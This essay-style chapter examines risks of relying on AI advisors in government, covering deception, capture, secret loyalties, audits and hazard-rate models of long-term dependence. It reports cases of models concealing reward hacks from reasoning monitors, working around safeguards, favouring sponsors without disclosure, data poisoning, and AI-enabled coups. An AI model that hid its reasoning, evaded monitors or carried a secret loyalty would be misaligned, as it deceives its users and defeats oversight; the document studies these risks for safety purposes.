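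Finnveden suggests some checks that do not require a complete set of right answers. Evaluators could test whether people become better or worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing related questions with the AI. They could also ask the AI pairs of similar questions, only one of which bears on a subject where they suspect bias, and see whether its tone or sources change. For the laboratory advisor, a ministry could disguise old designs whose faults investigators later discovered, and count how many of those faults the advisor finds. This would supply some ground truth, but only about known kinds of fault.

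### Deception for the system's own ends

In the last case, the advisor has found the ventilation fault and conceals it. Perhaps it expects to run the laboratory's equipment and wants that access. A system that flatters its users doesn't try to hide its flattery, and rewording the question may reveal it. A capable deceiver would give everyone the same false answer, prepare good reasons for it, and tell the truth whenever it expected someone to check. The minister would have almost no chance of noticing the deception by herself.

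*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains how ordinary training could push a system in this direction. The paper considers a system that is rewarded for completing its mission and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the system earns 10 points for finishing a task by breaking a rule, earns 4 for doing what it can within the rules, and loses 20 if caught. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, breaking the rule averages 6 points, so training favours it. If the monitor caught half of all violations, breaking the rule would average 0. But training can also make the system better at evading the monitor, which lowers the chance of being caught again.

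Baum argues that such a system may come to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of evidence about what people want, and may follow them only where it recognises alignment training. He bases this on an analysis of incentives, not an experiment. A habit of breaking rules to finish assigned tasks falls short of the system having its own aim, but it does give the system practice in avoiding detection.

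An example from Google shows how training can teach a model to conceal. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning.

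By the end of the run, words associated with hacking appeared 61 per cent less often in the model's reasoning. Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. But features typical of hacking had become 26 per cent more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks the model did not mention had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

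Training in this run lowered the reward when the model mentioned a shortcut, and the model mentioned fewer shortcuts. This does not show that the model intended to deceive anyone, and the run was not part of any released model. But a minister who relied on her advisor's written reasoning would be misled whether or not the advisor intended it. If the developers had penalised every mention of a ventilation problem that later proved harmless, the advisor might have learned to leave out ventilation problems, including the real one.

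*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had occasionally worked around safeguards, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it monitored, to finish a user's task rather than to pursue an aim of its own. The company found no long-running strategic deception, but the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what its reasoning shows and at carrying out side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. There is little sign that this model deceives people for its own ends, but the skills it would need to do so are improving.

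### An advisor without aims of its own

A system with no aims would have no reason to conceal the fault, so some researchers want to build advisors that have none. An early version of this idea is the oracle AI, which *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI system but would remain potentially dangerous. Confining a system to answers limits what it can do directly, but it could still have aims and pursue them through its answers, for example by saying that the laboratory was safe in order to get it built.

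*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to have no aims of its own. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty. The system learns to explain what it observes and gets no reward for pleasing people or imitating them. If an architect's report describes a building's ventilation as sound, the system should therefore consider possible explanations for that statement, including that the ventilation is sound or that the architect wants the contract.

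The final answer weights each theory by its probability. Suppose the system assigns a 90 per cent probability to a theory on which the laboratory has a 0.1 per cent chance of an escape each year, and a 10 per cent probability to a theory on which the chance is 3 per cent. The combined estimate is about 0.4 per cent, and most of it comes from the less probable theory. An advisor that reported only the more probable theory's estimate would understate the risk by a factor of about four.

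If Scientist AI worked as intended, it would have no reason to flatter or deceive, but it could still make mistakes. It also would not be entirely free of epistemic misalignment, because where the data are not enough to choose between theories, its answer depends on the probability it first assigned to each. An honest version would report wide uncertainty in those cases, and a minister might prefer a rival product that sounded more certain.

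A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the chance of an escape over ten years is 20 per cent if the laboratory operates and 1 per cent if it stays closed, and the minister will open it unless the forecast exceeds 10 per cent. Any forecast above 10 per cent keeps the laboratory closed, which makes the true chance 1 per cent, and any other forecast leads her to open it, which makes the true chance 20 per cent, so no single forecast can be correct. The advisor can avoid the problem by giving both conditional forecasts, but only the one for the option she chooses can be checked against what happens.

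In other cases, several different forecasts can each be self-fulfilling. Suppose that a published forecast of a 5 per cent chance of war keeps two rival states calm, so that the chance really is 5 per cent, while a forecast of 98 per cent makes them mobilise, so that it really is 98 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the 98 per cent forecast gets the better average Brier score (about 0.02 against 0.05) because near-certain events are easier to predict. A system that understood its own influence and sought only the best score would predict war, even if it had no hostility towards anyone.

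*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a way to remove this incentive. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the system's answer, and a program later scores it against what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer but it isn't scored. The system then gains only by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast, which is close to what the minister wants to know before deciding whether to intervene. The method needs questions whose outcomes are known soon enough to score, and a government willing to go without advice occasionally. It cannot train a system on forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score them.

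Forethought thinks people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before self-affecting predictions became a serious problem, which should leave plenty of time to prepare. That seems right for predictions that work through public opinion. But predictions from a cabinet's AI advisor could become a serious problem much earlier, because the advisor needs the trust of only one person with the power to close the laboratory.

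The other main objection is that people can easily turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. A short program can ask it which step would best achieve some goal, carry out the step, report the result and ask again. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that there will be strong economic pressure to do this, because systems that act are more useful than systems that only inform. Bengio and colleagues expect that others may build AI agents despite the risks, and suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm. The guardrail would help only where developers installed it and let it block actions.

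A government can also close this loop without any program if its ministers ask their advisor every week what to do and then do it. The advisor may have no aims of its own, but together they pursue whatever aim the question contains. If the question is only how to prevent a virus from escaping, an honest answer might be to close every virus laboratory in the country, including the ones that make vaccines.

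## Capture: advisors that serve someone else

Suppose a maker of ventilation systems pays the company that runs the government's laboratory advisor, and the company instructs the advisor to speak well of that maker's products. The minister asks whether her laboratory's design is safe, and the advisor says it is. From the company's point of view, the advisor has worked perfectly, because it followed its instruction.

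A captured advisor secretly serves someone other than the people it advises. It need not be misaligned, because it may do exactly what its controller wants. Progress on alignment alone therefore does not protect against capture. It could even make capture more attractive, because a system that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a dishonest controller.

Capture depends on secrecy because people can allow for a bias they know about. If the ventilation salesman had signed the advice, the minister would have discounted it. But secrecy can be partial, since a company might disclose its sponsors in a document that hardly any users read.

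A captor can act at four points. It can change the training data, which is the text a model learns from, or the training goals, which determine the behaviour that developers reward. It can change the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. It can also control access to the service. Anyone with permission to edit the system prompt can change it in minutes, but somebody may find the altered text. Changing what the model has learned takes more work but leaves no written instruction to find.

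### Developers and owners

The company that develops a model can act at all four points, and it has an interest in how the model describes it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour their makers. They collected 206 damaging news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models about them, using 25 forms of question, such as whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company. The analysis allowed for how bad each scandal was and how lenient each model was in general, and looked for any extra leniency towards a model's own maker.

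On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means that a company's models answer entirely favourably about their maker and entirely unfavourably about everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04, while Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's showed no clear favouritism. Biases of this size are hard to see in any single answer, and establishing them took thousands of answers.

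The experiment does not identify the cause. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or trained them on employees' writing that happened to flatter it. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the tendency without anyone's influence, which would be misalignment. In all three cases, an official who asked for advice about the company would get a slanted answer.

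On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines someone who is deciding how to regulate OpenAI or Google, asks ChatGPT for advice, and gets a proposal that is very favourable to OpenAI. A ministry would face the same problem if it asked its AI advisor whether to switch to a competitor's. Forethought warns of trust lock-in, a state in which trust in an undeserving advisor sustains itself, for instance because the advisor recommends itself. This could begin with a tool designed to manipulate its users, but Forethought thinks it may be more likely to begin with a mediocre product that became popular early and, for commercial reasons, praises itself and disparages its rivals.

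A company's owner may also have political views to promote. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found that it had standing instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who controls the company, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who he said had made it without asking anyone. The company reversed the change.

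In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics such as baseball. xAI said that on 14 May someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the system around the clock.

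In July, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that because it had no opinions of its own, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. If that explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to consult its owner. xAI responded by adding an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

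All three problems were conspicuous, so users discovered them quickly. Someone who wanted to influence a cabinet would alter the answers to only a few important questions. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often capture succeeds.

### Governments

A state can use laws to influence AI advisors. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold core socialist values, and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee turned such requirements into tests. Developers should reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful. Models should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that the rules treat as improper, and no more than 5 per cent of another set. The second set covers subjects such as China's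 political system and history, so a developer cannot comply by making its model avoid politics.

These rules are public, and a user who knows about them can take them into account. But a company abroad might build an advisory service on a Chinese model and sell it under another name. Its customers might then receive answers shaped by Chinese law without knowing it.

The United States has used government purchasing to influence AI models. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers must not build into a model's answers. It allows judgments that users ask for or can readily see, and developers can satisfy the neutrality requirement by disclosing material such as the standing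 instructions they give a model.

Disclosure makes capture harder, but the order also lets a government with its own political opinions decide what counts as neutral. A developer that doesn't want to train two models might give all its customers the version that the US government accepts.

Governments can also control access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts the episode. For 19 days, people who relied on those models had to use something else. The withdrawal was not itself a case of capture, since it was public and did not change the models' answers.

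Most customers can manage for 19 days with a weaker model, but a society that depends on its AI advisors might not. If a foreign government lost its advisor during a naval crisis, whoever could restore the service would have great power over that government, and might be its opponent in the crisis. The threat of withdrawal could also change the advice, because a developer that feared another order would have a reason to train its models not to annoy the officials who could issue one.

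### Advertisers

Advertisers have to pay whoever controls a model because they don't control it themselves. OpenAI began showing ads in the United States on 9 February to adults using its free service or low-cost Go subscription (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service by 21 October, when the company extended it to 89 countries.

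OpenAI says that the advertisements in ChatGPT do not influence its answers and that advertisers cannot see users' conversations. If so, they resemble advertisements printed beside a newspaper article and do not amount to capture. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what could happen without this separation. The researchers set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with standing instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

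Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 per cent. But a model that recommends sponsored options less often may still fail to disclose the sponsorship. In a test of disclosure, Claude 4.5 Opus did not mention it 98 per cent of the time.

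The experiment is worrying mainly because a mild suggestion in the standing instructions was enough to make most of the models act against their users' interests. The advertisements themselves are less of a concern here, since a cabinet will presumably pay for a service without them and an overpriced flight doesn't endanger anyone. But an arms manufacturer could pay an operator to add a similar suggestion, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility that a political party could pay to influence answers about politics.

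### Attackers and insiders

An attacker without authority or money can still try to plant misleading material in a model's training data, much of which developers collect from the public internet. *AI Integrity*'s (2026) table of possible attackers lists this as the route open to terrorists. A hostile state has several others, such as breaking into a developer's network, recruiting its staff or compromising its suppliers.

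In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger models needed about as many poisoned documents as the smaller ones, although they were trained on far more text. An attacker might therefore succeed by controlling only a small share of the training data.

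That experiment only made models produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A lasting preference for someone's interests is more complicated. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician in certain circumstances, which took much more training than a fixed response to a fixed phrase. The figure of 250 documents shows that poisoning a model can take little effort, but it is not an estimate of the effort needed to capture a cabinet's advisor.

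An insider already has the access that an outside attacker has to obtain. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They think the most dangerous insiders are those whom a hostile state or criminal group recruits and directs. Someone changed Grok's instructions in February and again in May, without any sign of such backing. If xAI's accounts are accurate, whoever made each change needed only access, because the company had no effective review to stop them.

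Martin and Mercer apply the same definition to AI systems. A ministry gives its advisor confidential papers and access to its decisions, as it would a senior official. An attacker who captured the advisor would therefore gain an insider in every office that used it.

### Secret loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. One of their main concerns is secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor without operators, auditors or users being told. That actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

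The head of an AI company who wanted to create such a loyalty today would need help from engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect this obstacle to weaken as AI systems take over AI development. One person with enough authority could then instruct the systems to build the loyalty into their successors, and each generation could pass it to the next. If the models behaved normally in tests, governments and armed forces might adopt them widely before the loyalty had any visible effect.

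A coup normally needs many people to cooperate or at least stand aside, and their ability to refuse is an important protection. Military AI systems with a secret loyalty could remove that protection by replacing soldiers who might have disobeyed. AI advisors with such a loyalty could weaken it without commanding anyone. On the night of a coup, they could tell the defence minister that reports of troop movements were false, assure judges that an emergency decree was lawful, and advise opposition leaders to wait until morning.

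If the people who took power could keep it permanently, the result would be an existential catastrophe of the kind Ord describes, in which humanity survives in a society that nobody can escape. Nobody has shown that a deployed model has a secret loyalty of this kind. The argument is about what could happen once AI systems are more capable and states rely on them more.

### A captured model and a bribed official

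Governments have always had corrupt advisors and have often survived them. A bribed official can influence the decisions he handles, but he may ask for more money, boast, confess or retire, and colleagues who have not been bribed may disagree with him. A captured model can give the same slanted advice to every official who uses it. If officials in different ministries compare the advice they received, they may mistake agreement between copies of the model for independent confirmation.

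Suppose 20 ministries each rely on one human advisor, and each advisor has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. There is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one is corrupt, but only about a one in 90 million chance that ten or more are. If all 20 ministries instead use one model with the same 5 per cent chance of being captured, there is a 5 per cent chance that they all get corrupt advice. On average, one ministry in 20 gets corrupt advice under either arrangement, but with the shared model either all of them get it or none do.

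Real officials are not independent, since a foreign intelligence service or a political party may recruit several of them, so widespread corruption is much more likely than one in 90 million. Still, each additional recruit is someone who might reveal the scheme, a risk that additional copies of a model don't add. An advantage of the shared model is that discovering the capture in one copy exposes it in all of them, and the government can stop using them on the same day.

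### What it would take to inspect an advisor

Software is easier to examine than people in some important ways. Unlike with a human official, an investigator can put a question to 10,000 copies of a model, then change one name in it and ask new copies that don't remember the first version. Finke and Casper used this advantage when they put hundreds of stories to 21 models. Shulman argues on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could be more transparent than humans, so that people could verify how an advisor works and prove it to one another.

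Their method worked because the bias affected many answers. A loyalty that affected only one answer in 10,000 would be much harder to find. An auditor would need to ask about 30,000 random questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such answer, and would still have to recognise it as suspicious. If the loyalty appeared only during a coup, ordinary questions would never reveal it.

Lamerton and Roger questioned the models in five ways to try to expose the loyalty they had created. None of the methods worked without the politician's name, even when the questions drew on knowledge of the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. With the name, the most successful method worked on one model in about one in six attempts. Another AI model did better by reading samples of the training data and identifying planted examples, although it became less precise when these were mixed with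 more harmless data.

Because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, auditors may be able to guess who it is. They could list the people and states with the means and motive to arrange one, and test for loyalty to each. But these results suggest that auditors would also need to see the training data, which a developer may regard as a trade secret. The developer would have to keep complete records of the data and of every change to the training goals, and insiders must not be able to alter those records.

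The auditors would also need proof that the model they examined was the one answering the minister, with the same standing instructions. A certificate issued on 13 May 2025 would not have shown what Grok was doing on 14 May. And they would have to prevent the model from recognising an audit and behaving better during it. In Finke and Casper's experiment, the newest models from the four companies with a clear bias showed the least favouritism. This may be real progress, but these models may also have been better at recognising tests.

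Finally, someone has to pay the auditors. Martin and Mercer compare technology companies' funding of research on AI safety and security with the tobacco industry's funding of research on smoking. Forethought suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives could focus on evaluating advisors publicly, which could cost less than building their own. Governments could also let rival political factions appoint auditors, since each faction would have good reason to check advisors for loyalty to its rival.

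## Hazard-rate models of lasting dependence

A society that depends on its advisor needs it to stay sound indefinitely, long after any audit. A chance of failure that is negligible over a few years can therefore matter a great deal over many centuries. The usual way to model this is with a hazard rate, the probability that something fails during a period, given that it has survived to the start of that period. Here the failure is an existential catastrophe and the period is a century.

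At a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. *What is existential security* quotes a passage of *The Precipice* in which Ord points out that this is only 5 per cent of the time humanity has already survived.

### Step risks and state risks

People face a step risk once, when they move to a new condition, and a state risk for as long as a condition lasts. According to the EA Forum's online reference entry *State vs. step risk*, the distinction appears to come from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Asteroids are a state risk, since a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The development of very powerful AI is perhaps the clearest step risk, because the danger arises during the transition and a longer transition is not generally more dangerous.

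Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient who survives an appendix operation is then out of danger, but a heart transplant patient must take anti-rejection drugs for life, and an interruption in the supply could kill him twenty years later.

As with the transplant, building a trustworthy AI advisor looks like a step risk, because the developers either succeed or fail. Depending on the advisor is a state risk, because in any century someone could capture it or its judgment could go wrong. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that Bostrom considers the state risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. A full comparison would also include the state risk of depending on the advisor afterwards,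 since that dependence might last far longer than the wait would have.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a technology will bring a one-time risk or a lasting one. In 1945 the invention of nuclear weapons might have looked like a one-time risk, but the danger has lasted ever since, rising and falling with relations between states.

In *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017), Anders Sandberg tried treating humanity as a life insurer treats a customer, with a table of the chances of dying at each age. He concluded that nobody knows enough to fill in such a table sensibly, but the exercise did suggest that people should reduce state risks as early as possible. The models below have the same limitation. They can show how one quantity depends on another, but their numbers are assumptions.

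### How much depends on the later risk

Thorstad's argument in *High risk, low reward* starts from a very simple model, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. The hazard rate, r, is also the same in every century, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is then (1 − r)ⁱ, and adding up the value of all future centuries, each weighted by the chance of reaching it, gives

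V = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if r is 20 per cent, and 999 if r is 0.1 per cent.

In this model, reducing the risk in the present century alone achieves little. Cutting it by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the value of r, so even removing all the danger for a hundred years would be worth only one extra century, because the same danger would return in the next. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by nine-tenths in every century, however, would be worth 45 centuries.

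Thorstad then adds a time of perils. The risk stays at r for N centuries and afterwards drops to a lower level for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S,

where S is the value of the safer future. The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the perils themselves, and it is always less than fv. The rest is the extra chance of reaching the safer future, multiplied by what that future is worth.

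Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century, the perils last two centuries, and some action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent. The chance of surviving both centuries rises from 64 to 65.6 per cent, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. If the later risk is 1 per cent per century, the safer future is worth about 100 centuries, so the action is worth about 1.6 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01 per cent, the safer future is worth about 10,000 centuries and the same action is worth about 160. The table also gives Thorstad's results for longer perils, in centuries of human existence.

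| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If the period of high existential risk is short, each tenfold fall in the later risk makes an action that helps humanity survive this century about ten times as valuable. If AI advice ends that period, the later risk includes the risk that the advisor fails, so the value of surviving this century depends heavily on how often advisors fail in later centuries.

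The bottom row is very demanding. Thorstad reports Ord's estimate that natural dangers alone pose a risk of one in 10,000 per century, which is already 0.01 per cent. To stay within that figure, a society would have to reduce the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes by at least as much as its advisors added.

### Adding an advisor to the model

Thorstad's models leave AI out, but it is easy to add an advisor to them. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *b* be the risk per century without AI advice, *e* the share of that risk which sound advice would prevent, and *a* the risk that comes from the advisor's own failure. When the later risks are small, the risk per century with advice is about

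(1 − *e*)*b* + *a*.

Suppose *b* is 20 per cent, advice prevents 99 per cent of that, and the advisor has a 1 per cent chance per century of causing a catastrophe. The old dangers now contribute 0.2 percentage points and the advisor contributes 1, so the total is 1.2 per cent. The society's risk per century has fallen by a factor of almost 17, and five-sixths of what remains comes from the advisor. If these rates never change, the society has about an 89 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years and a 30 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand. The probability that the advisor is what finally destroys it is also about five in six.

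| Share of old risk prevented (*e*) | Risk from advisor (*a*) | Total risk per century | Advisor's share of total | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | none | 20% | none | 5 centuries |
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 33% | 33 centuries |
| 99% | 1% | 1.2% | 83% | 83 centuries |
| 99.9% | 1% | 1.02% | 98% | 98 centuries |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 33% | 333 centuries |
| 99% | 15% | 15.2% | 99% | 7 centuries |

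Once advice has removed most of the old risk, improving it further adds very little to the average survival time. If the advice already removes 99 per cent of that risk, making it ten times better at preventing the old dangers adds 15 centuries to the average, while making the advisor ten times less likely to fail adds 250. The comparison does not show whether effort could reduce *a* that far.

Advice lowers the total risk whenever *a* is less than *eb*, the amount of old risk it prevents. With these numbers, *eb* is 19.8 per cent, so a society with no better option would be right to use an advisor that had a 15 per cent chance of destroying civilisation every century. That society would still expect to last only about seven centuries. Showing that AI advice reduces existential risk is therefore much easier than showing that it ends the time of perils, which requires both the remaining old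 risk, (1 − *e*)*b*, and the advisor's own risk, *a*, to be tiny. To reach a total of 0.01 per cent with each contributing half, advice would have to prevent all but one in 4,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and the advisor could have at most a one in 20,000 chance of failing in a century.

Some protective technologies fail even the easy test. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection systems. Ord and others think developing them would be a bad idea, because people would probably use the same technology for mining or war, and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth, by accident or on purpose, than to turn one away. The natural danger is so small that a slight chance of misuse is enough for a deflection system to do more harm than good. AI advice has much more room for error if *b* is as high as 20 per cent, but much less if sceptics are right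 that it is nearer to 0.1 per cent. At that level, an advisor with a 1 per cent chance of failure would make the total risk about ten times worse.

A society could compromise by following only a share *d* of the advice. If the benefit and the danger both grow in proportion to *d*, the risk is *b* − *d*(*eb* − *a*). With the numbers used above, following half the advice leaves a risk of 10.6 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for following all of it. In this version of the model, whenever following some of the advice reduces the risk, following all of it reduces the risk most. The assumption of proportion is doubtful, though, because a government that makes half its decisions itself keeps people who know how to make them, and they might catch a failing advisor early. In that case, following half the advice would lower *a* by more than half.

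The comparison between *a* and *eb* may also change over time. Thorstad discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that risk should eventually fall as societies grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad doubts this because he thinks most of the danger comes from new technology, rather than from consumption as in Aschenbrenner's model, and because he expects countries to spend too little on safety when most of the benefit goes to others. But suppose Aschenbrenner is right and *b* falls to 0.5 per cent. An advisor with a 1 per cent chance of failure would now double the risk, and a society that could return to deciding for itself should do so. A dependent society might be unable to, because its risk without the advisor might by then be far above 0.5 per cent, and it could be left relying on an advisor more dangerous than the threats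 it was adopted to reduce.

David Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, identifies 18 premises that the full case for aligned AI ending the time of perils may need. Some concern *e*, such as the premises that AI will be capable enough to deal with every other existential risk and that there are no unforeseen dangers. Others concern *a*, such as the premises that aligned AI will remain aligned indefinitely and that no bad actor will ever gain control of it. Bernard considers all the premises controversial and thinks it reasonable to give the whole case a low probability, though he notes that many of them are probably correlated. The perils end permanently only if the premises about *a* hold forever, which a century of good advice does not require.

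### If the risk keeps falling

Any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe eventually certain. When Thorstad's argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* appeared on an online forum, one reader objected that it depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate, since a population of 10²⁰ people should be harder to wipe out than one of 10¹⁰. This objection is convincing for a virus or a war, but less so for a failed advisor, because a civilisation does not become harder to mislead when more people consult the same system.

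Ord also expects the rate to change over time. In the passages that *What is existential security* quotes, he says humanity should first bring the risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it. He compares the total risk to a budget that all future generations have to share. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is just over 90 per cent.

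An advisor could start out much worse and do equally well. Suppose *a* is 5 per cent in the first century and halves in each century after that. The chance of never suffering an advisor failure is

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …,

which also comes to about 90 per cent. The results are so close because the yearly details hardly matter when the rates are small. What counts is their sum, and in both cases the rates add up to 10 percentage points. The timing is very different. In Ord's example about 40 per cent of the danger falls in the first five centuries. With the halving advisor, 97 per cent of it does, and half falls in the first century alone. The people who adopted such an advisor would be accepting most of the risk on behalf of everyone who came later.

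The rate also has to fall fast enough. If *a* were 5 per cent in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, it would approach zero, but the sum of the rates would grow without limit. The chance of avoiding failure would be about 77 per cent after 100 centuries and 49 per cent after a million, and would keep falling towards zero. If the rate halved until it reached 0.1 per cent and then stayed there, failure would come after about 1,000 more centuries on average.

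*What is existential security* adds that a constant rate would be sufficient if it were so low that something else would end humanity first. With a risk of one in 100 trillion per year, humanity could last a trillion years, perhaps until the stars died, with a total risk of only about 1 per cent, but no one has suggested how to make an advisor that reliable.

### If nobody knows whether the advisor is sound

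The risk can also appear to fall when no advisor is improving. Suppose a civilisation's advisors are equally likely to be sound, with a 0.01 per cent chance of failure per century, or rotten, with a 10 per cent chance. Nobody can tell which they are, and neither rate changes. The average risk in the first century is about 5 per cent.

Statisticians use models of this type when some cases may never fail. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) forecasts coups and similar transfers of power, and allows for countries that will never have one. Its forecast for a country is the hazard rate among countries at risk, multiplied by the probability that this country is at risk.

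In the calculation for advisors, a civilisation starts with a 50 per cent chance of having a rotten advisor, which would carry a hazard rate of 10 per cent per century. After 50 centuries, only about one in 200 civilisations with rotten advisors would survive, compared with more than 99 in 100 of those with sound ones. A surviving civilisation would therefore have about a 0.5 per cent chance of having a rotten advisor. Rotten advisors would then contribute about 0.05 percentage points to the survivors' average risk per century and sound ones nearly 0.01, so the average would have fallen from 5 per cent to about 0.06 per cent.

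Every advisor is as dangerous as it was on the first day, and half the civilisations have gone, but someone who could see only the survivors would think that safety had greatly improved. For people deciding now whether to depend on an advisor, dependence is a step risk. They make a nearly even bet once, and the result may take many centuries to appear. Surviving the first century would lower the chance that their advisor is rotten only from 50 to 47 per cent, and after a thousand years the chance would still be 26 per cent.

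This uncertainty makes a long future more likely than the average suggests. With a known risk of 5 per cent in every century, a civilisation would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 centuries. If its advisor is equally likely to be sound or rotten, the chance is 50 per cent. Anyone who applied the average rate for ever would be much too pessimistic about the civilisation's overall prospects, and too optimistic about its prospects with a rotten advisor.

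The example assumes that people would notice if their advisor failed. But if the failure trapped them in a bad form of society, they might count each century that passed as evidence that the advisor was sound.

### What error correction preserves

The best argument for a very low *a* comes from computing. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as humans could support institutions that keep the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about whether anyone will use AI this way.

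Their argument starts with storage. Computers hold information as separate digits, which makes exact copying possible. Suppose each copy of a digit has a one in 1,000 chance of damage in a year. If a system keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of a wrong digit is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in 100 million. The system can then repair the damaged copies and start the next year with all of them intact. This works only if the errors are independent, so an institution would also keep its copies far enough apart that one earthquake or meteor could not damage them all. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would then destroy the information.

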